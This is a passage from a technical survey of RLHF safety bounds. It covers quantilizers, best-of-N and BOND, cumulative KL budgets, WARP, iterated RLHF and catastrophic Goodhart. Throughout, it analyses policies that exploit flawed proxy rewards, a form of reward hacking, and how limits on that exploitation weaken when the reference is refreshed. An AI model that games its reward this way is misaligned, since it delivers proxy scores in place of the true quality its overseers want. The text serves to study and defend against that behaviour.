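Here ε is the oracle's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the base policy, and C_uni is 1 divided by the probability of the base policy's rarest response. They also constructed cases where the gap is at least proportional to ε·C_uni, so no method can avoid this dependence in general.

Suppose that informed people would never choose C in the running example, and that the oracle is right about everything else. It then errs on only one pair in 500, so ε is about 0.04. But C_uni is 1,000, which puts the bound above 100. A duality gap can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing even for an oracle this accurate. In this example the gap is in fact 1, because the oracle's equilibrium always answers C and loses every comparison with A.

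Sampling from a fixed base policy still offers some protection when N is small. With N = 100, C is among the candidates only about 10 percent of the time, so the final policy can't output it more often than that. But the theorem requires about 16,000 samples here, and C is almost certain to appear among that many.

### Later methods

Most recent work has kept the penalty and looked for faster ways to solve the regularized game. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) converges to the regularized equilibrium at a linear rate (the error shrinks by a constant factor per step) without solving an inner problem. *RSPO* (2025) proves that the latest policy converges for a broader family of penalties. All the Nash-learning algorithms that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) discusses also target the regularized equilibrium.

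Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, instead aim for the original equilibrium without COMAL's inner loop. They use an *optimistic* form of multiplicative weights, which can be written as

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t·exp(η·[2·P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

The bracket extrapolates the latest change in win rates one step ahead to approximate the win rate against the new policy, which COMAL has to solve for. After an initial period, the divergence from the equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

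The proof again assumes an equilibrium that includes every response. Its bound on the initial period grows at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of possible responses, although Chen and colleagues believe the bound is loose. In simulated games with 10 and 100 responses, their method did better than the alternatives. Magnetic Preference Optimization and two other methods that involve solving inner problems failed to converge, possibly because the team allowed only ten inner steps. The team lacked the resources to test its own method on a language model.

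These convergence results also assume that the preferences are fixed and known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most analyses make this assumption, whereas a developer has to learn the preferences from limited comparisons. If the developer retrains the preference model on new labels between refreshes, the equilibrium changes too. COMAL's inequality then shows progress only toward the current model's equilibrium, and a round that makes this progress can move the policy further from the equilibrium of people's actual preferences.

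## How a quantilizer's cost bound weakens when the base is replaced

Convergence to an equilibrium does not protect against harms that the preference model cannot detect. A *quantilizer* gives some protection because it limits expected harm to a fixed multiple of the expected harm under a trusted distribution, even if developers don't know what the harm is. But if they then treat the quantilizer's output as the new trusted distribution, the multiples compound, which weakens the bound relative to the original distribution.

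### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. The motive, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is that a system that maximizes a utility function may find unintended solutions if the function leaves out something people care about. For instance, a system told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash in the process.

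A quantilizer takes a base distribution π0, a utility function and a fraction q. It ranks all responses by utility, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and samples from those in proportion to π0. Each response y above the cutoff therefore has probability π0(y)/q. The remaining probability goes to the response at the cutoff, split in proportion to π0 if several are tied there. With q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

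Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. No response is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base, so

E_quantilizer[c] = Σ π_q(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ (π0(y)/q)·c(y) = (1/q)·E_π0[c].

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the base's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof makes no assumption about the utility function, so the bound holds even if that function is badly wrong.

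The converse also holds. A policy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost must satisfy it for a cost of 1 on a single response y and 0 on all others, so π(y) ≤ π0(y)/q. The cost bound and the limit on the density ratio are therefore equivalent. Among policies that meet this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility because it gives the best responses as much probability as the limit allows.

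The guarantee depends on the base having a low expected cost, including the cost of rare disasters. If one base response in 1,000 is catastrophic, a 0.01-quantilizer could produce a catastrophe 10 percent of the time, and at q = 0.001 the bound reaches 100 percent and rules nothing out. The calculation also doesn't offset costs with benefits, so if ordinary actions do great good and equally great harm, a quantilizer may keep the harm without the good. MIRI lists this as a situation where quantilizers behave poorly. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

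### Using the output as the next base

Suppose the developers apply a q-quantilizer, make its output the new base, and repeat with the same utility function. Let s be the total probability under π0 of all responses whose utility is at least some value u. Each round divides this total by q, capping the result at 1, so after k rounds it is the smaller of 1 and s/q^k. A single quantilizer with fraction q^k gives the same total for every u. Tied responses keep their relative probabilities in both cases, so the two distributions are identical.

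The running example shows how fast this grows. The table uses q = 0.1 and ranks the three responses by proxy reward.

| Rounds | A (ordinary) | B (good) | C (exploits the proxy) | Expected harm | Bound, 0.1/q^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

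After one round the result looks excellent, since the policy gives the good response 99 percent of the time, but after two more rounds it gives only C. Developers who compare each round with its own base will correctly find that no response became more than ten times as likely. But if they mistakenly keep using 0.1 as the base's expected harm, they will calculate a bound of 1 after every round, even as the actual expected harm rises to 100.

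Rebasing also changes which actions count as unusual. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid handing its task to a maximizer if doing so is very unusual under the base. Suppose this action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base and scores well. One round at q = 0.1 can raise that probability to 1 in 1,000, and four rounds with rebasing can raise it to 1.

If the utility function changes between rounds, the k rounds no longer reduce to one quantilizer, but the same argument limits the density ratio. Each round satisfies π_i ≤ π_{i−1}/q_i, so

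π_k(y)/π0(y) ≤ 1/(q_1·q_2·…·q_k).

Developers can limit how much the bound weakens overall by choosing the fractions in advance. Three rounds at q = 0.464 have the same bound as one at q = 0.1. They could continue forever without exceeding a fixed limit if the fractions approached 1 quickly enough. For example, if they keep the top 31.6 percent in the first round and then take the square root of the fraction each time (56.2 percent, then 75.0 percent, and so on), the product of the fractions never falls below 0.1.

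Abram Demski drew the general conclusion in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020): "Quantilizers bound risk, but iteration increases risk arbitrarily." If the base has a probability c of catastrophe, one quantilization raises it to at most c/q, and further rounds weaken the bound until it no longer limits the risk. In his scheme, people supply an initial distribution over question-answering systems and a way of scoring them. After the first quantilization, one selected system proposes the next distribution and another proposes the next scoring rule.

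That arrangement can compound faster than the simple chain above because every system depends on two systems from the level below. A system at level three depends on seven quantilizations, including its own. With q = 0.1 and independent draws, selection could make a particular combination of systems 10 million times as likely, compared with 1,000 times after three rounds of the simple chain. This limit is relative to the distributions that the systems themselves propose, which might be unsafe even without selection.

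Demski suggested that if each round made the systems better at recognizing catastrophes, later rounds could select against them, and the risks from all rounds might add up to very little. He did not see how to show that the improvement would be large enough. In the simple chain, a round at q = 0.1 can multiply the probability of catastrophe by ten, so better detection would have to remove nine-tenths of the catastrophic outputs just to keep the risk from rising.

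### When harm reaches the bound

Expected harm equals the bound when all the harm comes from responses whose probability rose by the full factor in every round. C meets this condition for three rounds because it has the highest proxy reward and causes all the harm. Its probability is then 1 and cannot rise in the fourth round, so the bound exceeds the expected harm. In general, expected harm cannot exceed the worst possible harm, H, so the bound is uninformative once it exceeds H.

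The bound is also loose when harm is unrelated to utility. If harmful responses are equally common at every level of utility, selecting the top tenth does not change expected harm, no matter how many rounds are run. After three rounds, expected harm would still be 0.1, a thousandth of the bound.

The unfavorable case is the one to plan for when a policy is trained on a proxy reward, because responses that exploit the proxy score highly and cause harm. As with repeated tilts, the effect over several rounds depends on whether the error persists. If many different responses exploit a flaw that only the first round's utility function has, and later functions treat those responses like any others, their total probability rises tenfold once and then stays about the same. If the reward model is frozen, the flaw persists and their total probability rises tenfold each round.

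If the developers learn after the first round that C deserves a score of 0 and correct the utility function, the next quantilizer removes C completely, because B alone fills the top tenth. Under repeated exponential tilts, C kept its accumulated score and took several corrected rounds to become rare again. But a quantilizer removes good responses just as completely. A's probability dropped to zero in the first round, and no later utility function can restore it unless the developers return to an earlier base.

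### Best-of-N and the moving anchor in BOND

A practical variant of the quantilizer draws N responses from the base, ranks them, and returns one of the best m at random. It satisfies the same kind of bound, because the N samples contain N·π0(y) copies of y on average and each copy is selected with probability at most 1/m, so the density ratio is at most N/m. With m = 1 this is *best-of-N* sampling, whose density ratio is at most N.

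Repeated best-of-N sampling compounds in the same way. The best of N winners, each the best of N samples, is the best of all N² samples, so k rounds are equivalent to best-of-N^k sampling from the original base. In the running example with N = 10, C's probability rises from 0.1 percent to 1.0, 9.5 and then 63 percent over three rounds. It rises less than under the quantilizer because several of the N samples may be C but only one is output.

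Best-of-N is popular but takes a lot of compute, since every answer requires N samples. *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a proof that, for a suitable N, best-of-N comes close to maximizing a win-rate objective. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) trained a policy to imitate the best-of-N distribution so that one sample would be enough. It measured the mismatch between the policy and that distribution with a weighted average of the KL divergence in both directions. One direction alone can spread the policy too widely, and the other alone can make it collapse onto a few responses.

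This training is difficult when N is large, because each example of the target requires N samples. Sessa and colleagues therefore used the compounding deliberately. They started with the supervised model as the anchor, trained the policy to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 sampling from the anchor, and applied a hard refresh after a set number of steps.

The experiment used news summarization, with a reward for summaries that the source text supports. Runs with a fixed anchor and N = 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, and those with a smaller N stopped sooner. Runs that updated the anchor every 1,000 steps kept raising the reward. At equal divergence from the original model, the two approaches did about equally well, as the N^k rule would suggest, but training in small steps took less compute.

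The team's practical algorithm, J-BOND, takes one response from the policy and two from the anchor for each prompt. It trains the policy to imitate the better anchor response and penalizes the policy's own response only when it scores below both. The anchor follows the policy through a soft refresh, which averages in a small share of the policy's current weights at each step. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaging in 2 percent per step raised reward as much as copying the weights every 50 steps, and the policy diverged much less from the original model. Google used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

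Sessa and colleagues say a moving anchor has the advantage that N and the penalty strength need not be chosen in advance. They also warn that too large an N will eventually cause over-optimization. But choosing N is what limits the density ratio. With a fixed anchor and N = 16, no response becomes more than 16 times as likely as under the original model. With a moving anchor, best-of-2 raises that limit to 16 after four exact rounds and above 1,000 after ten. In their runs, divergence from the original model rose steadily throughout training, as expected from compounding, since each doubling of N eventually adds about 0.69 nats. J-BOND's optional KL penalty slows the movement but cannot stop it, because the penalty is also measured against the moving anchor.

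The team conjectured that best-of-N resists reward hacking better than ordinary RLHF, partly because it uses only the ranking of responses. This helps when the proxy exaggerates a score, since C would be no more likely if its reward were 2 million instead of 2, but not when the proxy wrongly ranks a response first. The released Gemma 1.1 7B model did better on safety than Mistral's 7B model, but the two differ in too many ways for this to be evidence about the anchor.

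Training weakens the guarantee further, because the bound applies to the exact best-of-N or quantilizer distribution and not to a network trained to imitate it. Suppose a network should assign 1 percent probability to C and 99 percent to B, as after the first quantilizer round, but assigns 5 percent to C. Its KL divergence from the target is only 0.04 nats, which would look like a good fit, but its expected harm is five times the bound.

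### The density ratio under an exponential tilt

The exponential tilt satisfies a similar bound if the rewards have a limited range. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a prompt. The normalizing factor Z is the average of exp(r/β) under π0, so it is at least the smallest value of exp(r/β), and the density ratio exp(r/β)/Z is at most exp(R/β). After k rounds with the same reward and β, the density ratio relative to π0 is at most exp(kR/β).

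| Method | Limit on the density ratio, one round | Limit after k rounds | Bound on harm after three rounds | Actual harm after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1/q | 1/q^k | 100 | 100 |
| Best-of-10 | N | N^k | 100 | 63 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 1 | exp(R/β) | exp(kR/β) | 40 | 12 |

The tilt did less harm here because β = 1 is a milder setting, with a limit of 7.4 per round instead of 10. At β = 0.1, the per-round limit would be 485 million. The tilt's bound is also harder to rely on because it depends on R. Developers choose q and N, but they rarely know the highest reward a learned network could give any string of text. If some strange response scores far above everything in the test data, the true R is much larger than the measured one.

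In the two-penalty update, where π0 keeps a share a of the penalty, the density ratio never exceeds exp(R/(aβ)). It might seem that a quantilizer could get the same protection by mixing some of the original base into each new one. This works only if the original's share is very large. With a base of a·π0 + (1 − a)·π_t, the limit on the density ratio, ρ_t, follows

ρ_{t+1} = [a + (1 − a)·ρ_t]/q.

The ratio settles at a finite value only if 1 − a is less than q. At q = 0.1, the original base must make up more than 90 percent of the mixture. At 95 percent, the ratio levels off at 19 and C stays below 2 percent. With an equal mixture, C reaches 100 percent in the fourth round, only one round later than with no mixing. The geometric mixture in the two-penalty update is more protective because it averages log-probabilities, so a response that is rare under π0 is still penalized even when it is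 likely under the latest policy.

### Many decisions from one base

Each replacement of the base raises the factor in the quantilizer's cost bound, but answering more prompts with the same base does not. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts with a 0.1-quantilizer, always using π0 as the base. If harms from separate answers add up, the total is at most ten times what π0 would have caused on the same prompts. With more prompts, the total harm would be greater, but the factor would still be ten.

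Increases in probability multiply across decisions when the harm depends on a combination of them. If ten quantilized answers together form a dangerous plan, each can be ten times as likely as under π0, and the whole plan can be 10 billion times as likely. This is one reason for MIRI's warning that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The same problem can arise within a single response if the model quantilizes each token. At q = 0.5, the probability of any next token would at most double, but a particular 200-token response could become about 10⁶⁰ times as likely. The protection is much stronger if the quantilizer ranks whole responses or plans and applies q once.

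Ranking whole plans becomes impractical when an agent acts for a long time and each action affects the situations it meets later. One extension of the quantilizer handles this by limiting how often the agent reaches each situation, or *state*. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later visits counting for less, and let σ be a trusted reference policy. Every state carries an unknown penalty, and the developers assume only that σ's average penalty is at most 1. They look for the policy with the best reward after subtracting η times the worst penalty consistent with that assumption. The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state that π visits most often relative to σ, so the *quantilal* policy maximizes

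E_π[r] − η·max_s [d_π(s)/d_σ(s)].

Staying with σ would give E_σ[r] − η. The chosen policy must do at least as well, so its largest ratio is at most 1 + R/η, where R is now the range of rewards across states. This limit does not depend on how many actions the agent takes. With geometric discounting, an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The method assumes that penalties add up over states. The limit covers a harm that depends on the order of events only if each state's description records the relevant history.

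A quantilal policy is therefore, in one sense, safer to run for a long time than a chain of separately quantilized actions, but it has no similar protection against replacing σ. If the developers make each quantilal policy the reference for the next, the ratios multiply, and after k replacements the limit relative to the original σ is (1 + R/η)^k. With R = 1 and η = 0.5, the agent can visit a dangerous state at most three times as often as σ does, however long it runs. After five replacements, the limit is 243 times as often.

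## Measuring divergence from the original checkpoint

Divergence measured from a moving reference resets to zero at every refresh, but the *cumulative divergence* from the original checkpoint, KL(π_k ‖ π0), does not. Developers can estimate it by sampling responses from the current policy π_k and averaging log π_k(y|x) − log π0(y|x). This requires a stored copy of π0 and one extra pass over the samples.

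The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so an average of only 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over a 200-token response. Averaging over prompts can also hide large divergence on a few of them, since a mean of 5 nats could come from 5 nats on every prompt or from 500 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. Sampling noise is easier to deal with. Zhang and Ba propose a "Top-k" estimator that lies between an exact calculation and a sampled one and is unbiased for any k. They use it with a moving-average anchor, but it would work equally well with π0.

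### Why small rounds make a large total

The table follows the three-response example for five exact rounds at β = 1, with a refresh after each.

| Round | KL from the previous policy | Sum of the rounds so far | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.18 |

No round's KL exceeds 0.19 nats, and the five rounds sum to 0.75 nats, but the final policy is 4.18 nats from π0. The sum differs from the KL to π0 because each round's KL is averaged over outputs of the policy at the end of that round, whereas the KL to π0 is averaged over outputs of the final policy.

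In an exact round, log(π_j/π_{j−1}) = r/β − log z_j, where z_j is that round's normalizing factor. Averaged over π_j, this is the round's own divergence, E_j[r]/β − log z_j. Averaged over the final policy π_k, it is E_k[r]/β − log z_j, which is larger by (E_k[r] − E_j[r])/β. The log-ratios of all the rounds add up to log(π_k/π0), so

KL(π_k ‖ π0) = Σ_j KL(π_j ‖ π_{j−1}) + (1/β)·Σ_j (E_k[r] − E_j[r]),

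with both sums running from j = 1 to k. The average proxy reward never falls from one exact round to the next, so the second sum is never negative. In the example it supplies 3.43 of the 4.18 nats. The first round moved the policy only 0.08 nats, but it accounts for 1.40 nats of the final total, because the responses it made more likely were rare then and are common now.

For small steps, the total divergence from the original checkpoint grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. A weak tilt of strength s = 1/β produces a divergence of about s²V/2, where V is the variance of the reward. After k rounds the strength is ks, so the total is about k² times the divergence of one round, while the sum of the per-round values is only k times as large. If each round moves the policy 0.001 nats, the per-round values sum to 0.1 nats after 100 rounds, but the total is about 10 nats (exactly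 10 if the reward has a normal distribution under π0). The total grows this fast because every round pushes the policy in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, it would stay near 0.1 nats. In the running example, the total at first grows even faster than the square, because the variance of the reward rises as B and C become more common. It then levels off below 6.9 nats, the divergence of a policy that always answers C.

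KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy's divergence from the original checkpoint can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive policies. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a billion under π0, 1 percent under π1 and 10 percent under π2, and all other probabilities change only through renormalization. Then KL(π1‖π0) is 0.15 nats and KL(π2‖π1) is 0.14 nats, but KL(π2‖π0) is 1.75 nats.

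The maximum log-ratio, max_y log(π(y)/π0(y)), is at most the sum of the per-round maxima, because density ratios multiply from round to round. That sum therefore also bounds the cumulative KL. In the example, the maxima are 1.84, 1.64, 1.33, 0.96 and 0.60, which add up to 6.37. This equals C's total log-ratio because C gained the most in every round. In practice, nobody can search all possible responses for the maximum, and a sample will usually miss the rare responses with the largest ratios.

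Total variation, which is the total probability that has moved from some responses to others, also obeys the triangle inequality, but it would be a poor replacement for KL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that if developers limit total variation, only actions that maximize the proxy reward become more likely, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted one. A limit of 0.1 lets the policy raise C's probability by 10 percentage points, whether C started at one in a thousand or one in a billion.

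### Setting a cumulative budget

A *cumulative budget* D requires KL(π_k ‖ π0) ≤ D for every policy π_k, no matter how many refreshes or separate training runs came before it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) states alignment in this form, as maximizing expected reward under a fixed limit on divergence from the original model. When the limit binds, the solution is the exponential tilt of π0 whose divergence from π0 is exactly D.

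The paper also shows that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and divergence must produce nearly the same policy. The calculation is short if a policy π uses the same budget as the best tilt π*. Then

KL(π ‖ π*) = (E_π*[r] − E_π[r])/β,

where β is the coefficient that gives π*. A refreshed run that gets all the proxy reward its budget allows must therefore end at the same policy as a fixed-reference run. But with a small β, even a slight shortfall leaves room for a real difference. At β = 0.05, a policy that falls 0.1 short in reward can be 2 nats from π*. This is how two runs could have similar proxy rewards and divergences and still differ in true quality, as they did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

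A team can choose D by estimating in advance how much reward each budget would provide. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) starts from the identity that the reward gained by the tilt equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between π0 and π* in both directions. It then rewrites this sum as a covariance under π0, so the entire trade-off can be estimated from the original model's responses without training anything.

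The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the sample. In the running example, 100 responses from π0 usually don't include C. A sample with only A and B, in their usual mix, would give a forecast average reward of 0.94 at β = 0.2, but the exact figure is 1.56, mostly because of C. If a run's average reward is much higher than forecast, the policy may be producing a kind of response that was missing from the sample, so its responses are worth reading.

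The simplest way to enforce the budget is a hard stop. The team measures cumulative divergence at regular intervals and keeps the last checkpoint within D. In the example, a budget of 0.5 nats would stop training after two rounds, with C at 3.2 percent.

An adaptive penalty like the one Ziegler and colleagues used is another option. For a cumulative budget, the controller that adjusts β has to measure divergence from π0 and adjust a penalty toward π0, even if the method also has a moving proximal center. A controller that measures divergence from the latest reference controls only how fast the policy drifts. If the controller treats the budget as a target, it also keeps weakening the penalty while divergence is below that target, until the policy has used the whole budget. A team that wants only a ceiling could let the controller raise β but never lower it below its starting value.

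### Pulling the weights back

A third approach moves the model's weights back toward an earlier point. Elastic Reset, for example, keeps a moving average of the weights during training. At intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and then resets the average to the original checkpoint. In tests on translation, a sentiment task and a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA 7B, it reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

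Resetting the average to π0 limits the drift, and the limit depends on how often the reset happens. Suppose every step moves the weights by the same amount in the same direction, and the average takes in 1 percent of the current weights per step. With a reset every 100 steps, π0 still makes up 37 percent of the average when the policy jumps to it. The policy then settles into a cycle that never takes it more than about 200 steps' worth of movement from π0, however long training runs. With a reset every 1,000 steps, π0's share is 0.004 percent, so the resets hardly pull the policy back.

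Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, also pull weights back, but toward a moving point. Each iteration of WARP has three stages:

1. Two or more copies of the model train separately with reinforcement learning. The reference for each is a moving average of its own weights.
2. The method merges the trained copies by spherical interpolation, which combines their weight changes while preserving the size of those changes.
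3. It moves the merged model back toward the weights from which the iteration began, usually keeping 30 percent of the change. The result is the starting point for the next iteration.

The third stage works because KL divergence falls faster than reward. Near the starting point, reward rises roughly in proportion to the weight change, but KL rises with its square. Keeping 30 percent of the weight change should preserve about 30 percent of the reward gain and only 9 percent of the KL. Ramé and colleagues found that reward fell proportionally less than KL, and that the interpolated models had a better trade-off between the two than any checkpoint from the training runs that produced them.

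This slows the drift without capping it, because each iteration pulls back toward its own starting point rather than toward π0. If every iteration makes the same change to the weights, five iterations at 30 percent add up to one and a half full changes, and fifty add up to fifteen. Pulling back toward π0 each time would cap the total at 0.43 of a full change (0.3/0.7). WARP does interpolate toward π0 after the final iteration, producing a range of models with different divergences. A team could choose one within its divergence budget.

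Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured KL from the supervised model throughout. They stopped any run that reached 200 nats, which a run without a penalty did after about 1,000 steps. With a fixed reference, reward leveled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. Runs with the moving-average reference reached higher reward, and for the same amount of training, their reward was at least as high at equal KL. The team had no gold model because its reward model was the largest available. They acknowledged that the reward model was accurate only at low KL, so the reward curves cannot show when over-optimization began.

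Side-by-side comparisons with other models provide a better check. On a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better" and 1 means "better", WARP's score against Mixtral 8x7B was 0.13 after the first iteration, 0.18 after the third and 0.17 after the fifth. After the third iteration, the proxy reward kept improving, though more slowly, while the judged quality stopped rising.

### Restarting or continuing in iterated RLHF

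In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three ways to start each iteration. They simulated human labelers with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four iterations, the latest policy answered 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and the gold model labeled pairs of its answers. They trained a new proxy on those labels, then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

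The policy could restart from the supervised model ("From SFT"), continue from the last policy ("Take last"), or start partway between the last policy and that policy's own starting point. Starting partway is WARP's third stage. It also refreshes the reference, because the KL penalty then measures divergence from the round's starting policy.

Divergence from the supervised model accumulated under both options that did not restart. By the fourth iteration, these runs began at a much higher KL than the restarted runs, and neither option achieved a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence than restarting did.

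Early over-optimization was also hard to reverse. The policies that continued from the last round over-optimized again in the second iteration, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies whose reward models used the same method of sampling old and new data improved in every iteration, so better reward models alone were not enough to recover an over-optimized policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which after long optimization leaves the policy's responses too similar for training to find better ones. Partial interpolation improved steadily on average, but it also did not recover the seeds that had over-optimized most.

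New preference data helped more than any way of combining reward models. Pooling the comparisons from all iterations worked best, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. In the first iteration, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative, whereas restarted policies in the fourth iteration kept positive scores even at high divergence. Pooling gave the last proxy four times as much data as the first, which explains part of its advantage. But a proxy trained on only the newest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first, so the source of the responses matters as well as their number. Gains shrank after three iterations, and some over-optimization remained in every setting.

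Averaging several proxies' scores helped little with the smaller reward models but more with the larger ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that optimizing the average of n reward models approaches the result of optimizing the true reward at a rate of 1/√n, provided that their errors cancel on average.

These results are better evidence about starting weights than about the reference policy. The penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02, and the choice of reference policy could hardly have mattered. Under the same weak penalty, even restarted policies moved hundreds of nats within one iteration, so restarting prevents drift from carrying over but does not limit divergence within an iteration. The policies and proxies were also very small. Wolf and colleagues chose the policy size partly because Gao and colleagues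 had found that it did not change the shape of the over-optimization curve. They expect interpolation to become more competitive when the reward models are larger, since larger ones over-optimize less. An experiment with a stronger penalty that varied the starting weights and the reference separately would show how much each contributes.

### What a budget guarantees about rare events

A budget of D nats limits how likely any harmful event can become, even if developers never identify the event. Suppose it has probability p0 under π0 and p under the trained policy. Grouping all responses into "event" and "no event" cannot increase the divergence, so

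p·log(p/p0) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p0)) ≤ D.

The left side is at least p·log(1/p0) − log 2, which gives the simpler bound

p ≤ (D + log 2)/log(1/p0).

With D = 5, an event's probability can rise from a base of one in a thousand to at most 82 percent, or from one in a billion to at most 27 percent. The table gives exact solutions to the first inequality.

| Budget D (nats) | Base probability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
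|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

The event's maximum probability again depends on its rarity only through the logarithm. At D = 5, making an event a million times rarer lowers that maximum only by a factor of three. By comparison, limiting the density ratio to 1,000 would keep the probability of the one-in-a-billion event at or below one in a million.

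Most published budgets are too large to rule out anything of practical interest. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats, and Anthropic's 2022 runs typically stayed below 100. At 100 nats, any event with a base probability above about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ could become certain. In the running example, keeping C below 1 percent would require a budget of 0.014 nats, but even the first round, which mostly moved probability to the good response, used 0.079.

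These figures are worst cases, in which the policy uses its whole divergence budget to make one event more likely. Training on a flawed proxy can come close. At 4.18 nats, the inequality allows C a probability of up to 69 percent, and the five exact rounds raised it to 59 percent. The table also shows why the budget has to cover total divergence from π0. Each of the five rounds stayed within 0.19 nats of its own reference, but a policy within 0.19 nats of π0 can give C a probability of at most 6 percent.

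The bound also assumes that developers know p0, or at least that it is very small. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questions this assumption for base policies trained to imitate people. It analyzes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which must assign some probability to many explanations of human behavior. If something simple but unprecedented happens, the imitator has no data on how people would respond, and an agent under a KL limit can switch to a simple reward-maximizing policy while adding little KL divergence. More training data hardly helps, because the safe KL budget grows extremely slowly. Behavior that people would never choose may therefore be much more likely under π0 than among people.

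### When reward errors have heavy tails

For some reward errors, no positive KL budget limits how high the average proxy reward can go. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−at) with a > 0. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any reward level and any positive KL budget, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL from the base below that budget.

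The policy in the proof usually samples from the base policy, but with probability c/t it gives a response that scores above t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t)·log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

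Suppose F(t) = 1/t³ for large t, with t = 1,000,000 and c = 100. The policy gives an extreme response once in 10,000 times, which adds at least 100 to the average reward with a KL divergence from the base of only about 0.003 nats. With an exponential tail, F(t) = exp(−t), adding 100 would require at least 95 nats. Kwa and colleagues call the first case *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is heavy-tailed but true utility is not, these policies can have a very high proxy reward and no more true utility than the base.

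Refreshing the reference makes the measured divergence of the next step even smaller. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the share of extreme responses from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 produces a policy that is 0.0014 nats from the refreshed reference but 0.034 nats from π0, about 24 times as far.

A controller that holds KL at a target may not help either. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme those exploits are. Once KL reaches the target, the policy can make exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or letting ordinary quality fall. When most of the reward already comes from exploits, the policy loses less reward by lowering ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore think true utility would probably end up near its base level, though their argument is informal.

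With light tails, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes true utility arbitrarily high. Independence is a strong assumption, and the team says it seems to fail in practice. Over-optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments may be an example, because responses that a proxy overrates can be worse than average.

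Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme errors may exist.

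These results suggest that current reward models don't usually fail through catastrophic Goodhart, but a proxy with light tails can still be unsafe. In the running example, C takes over even though the reward never exceeds 2. Developers can also remove heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but this may create a new error if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

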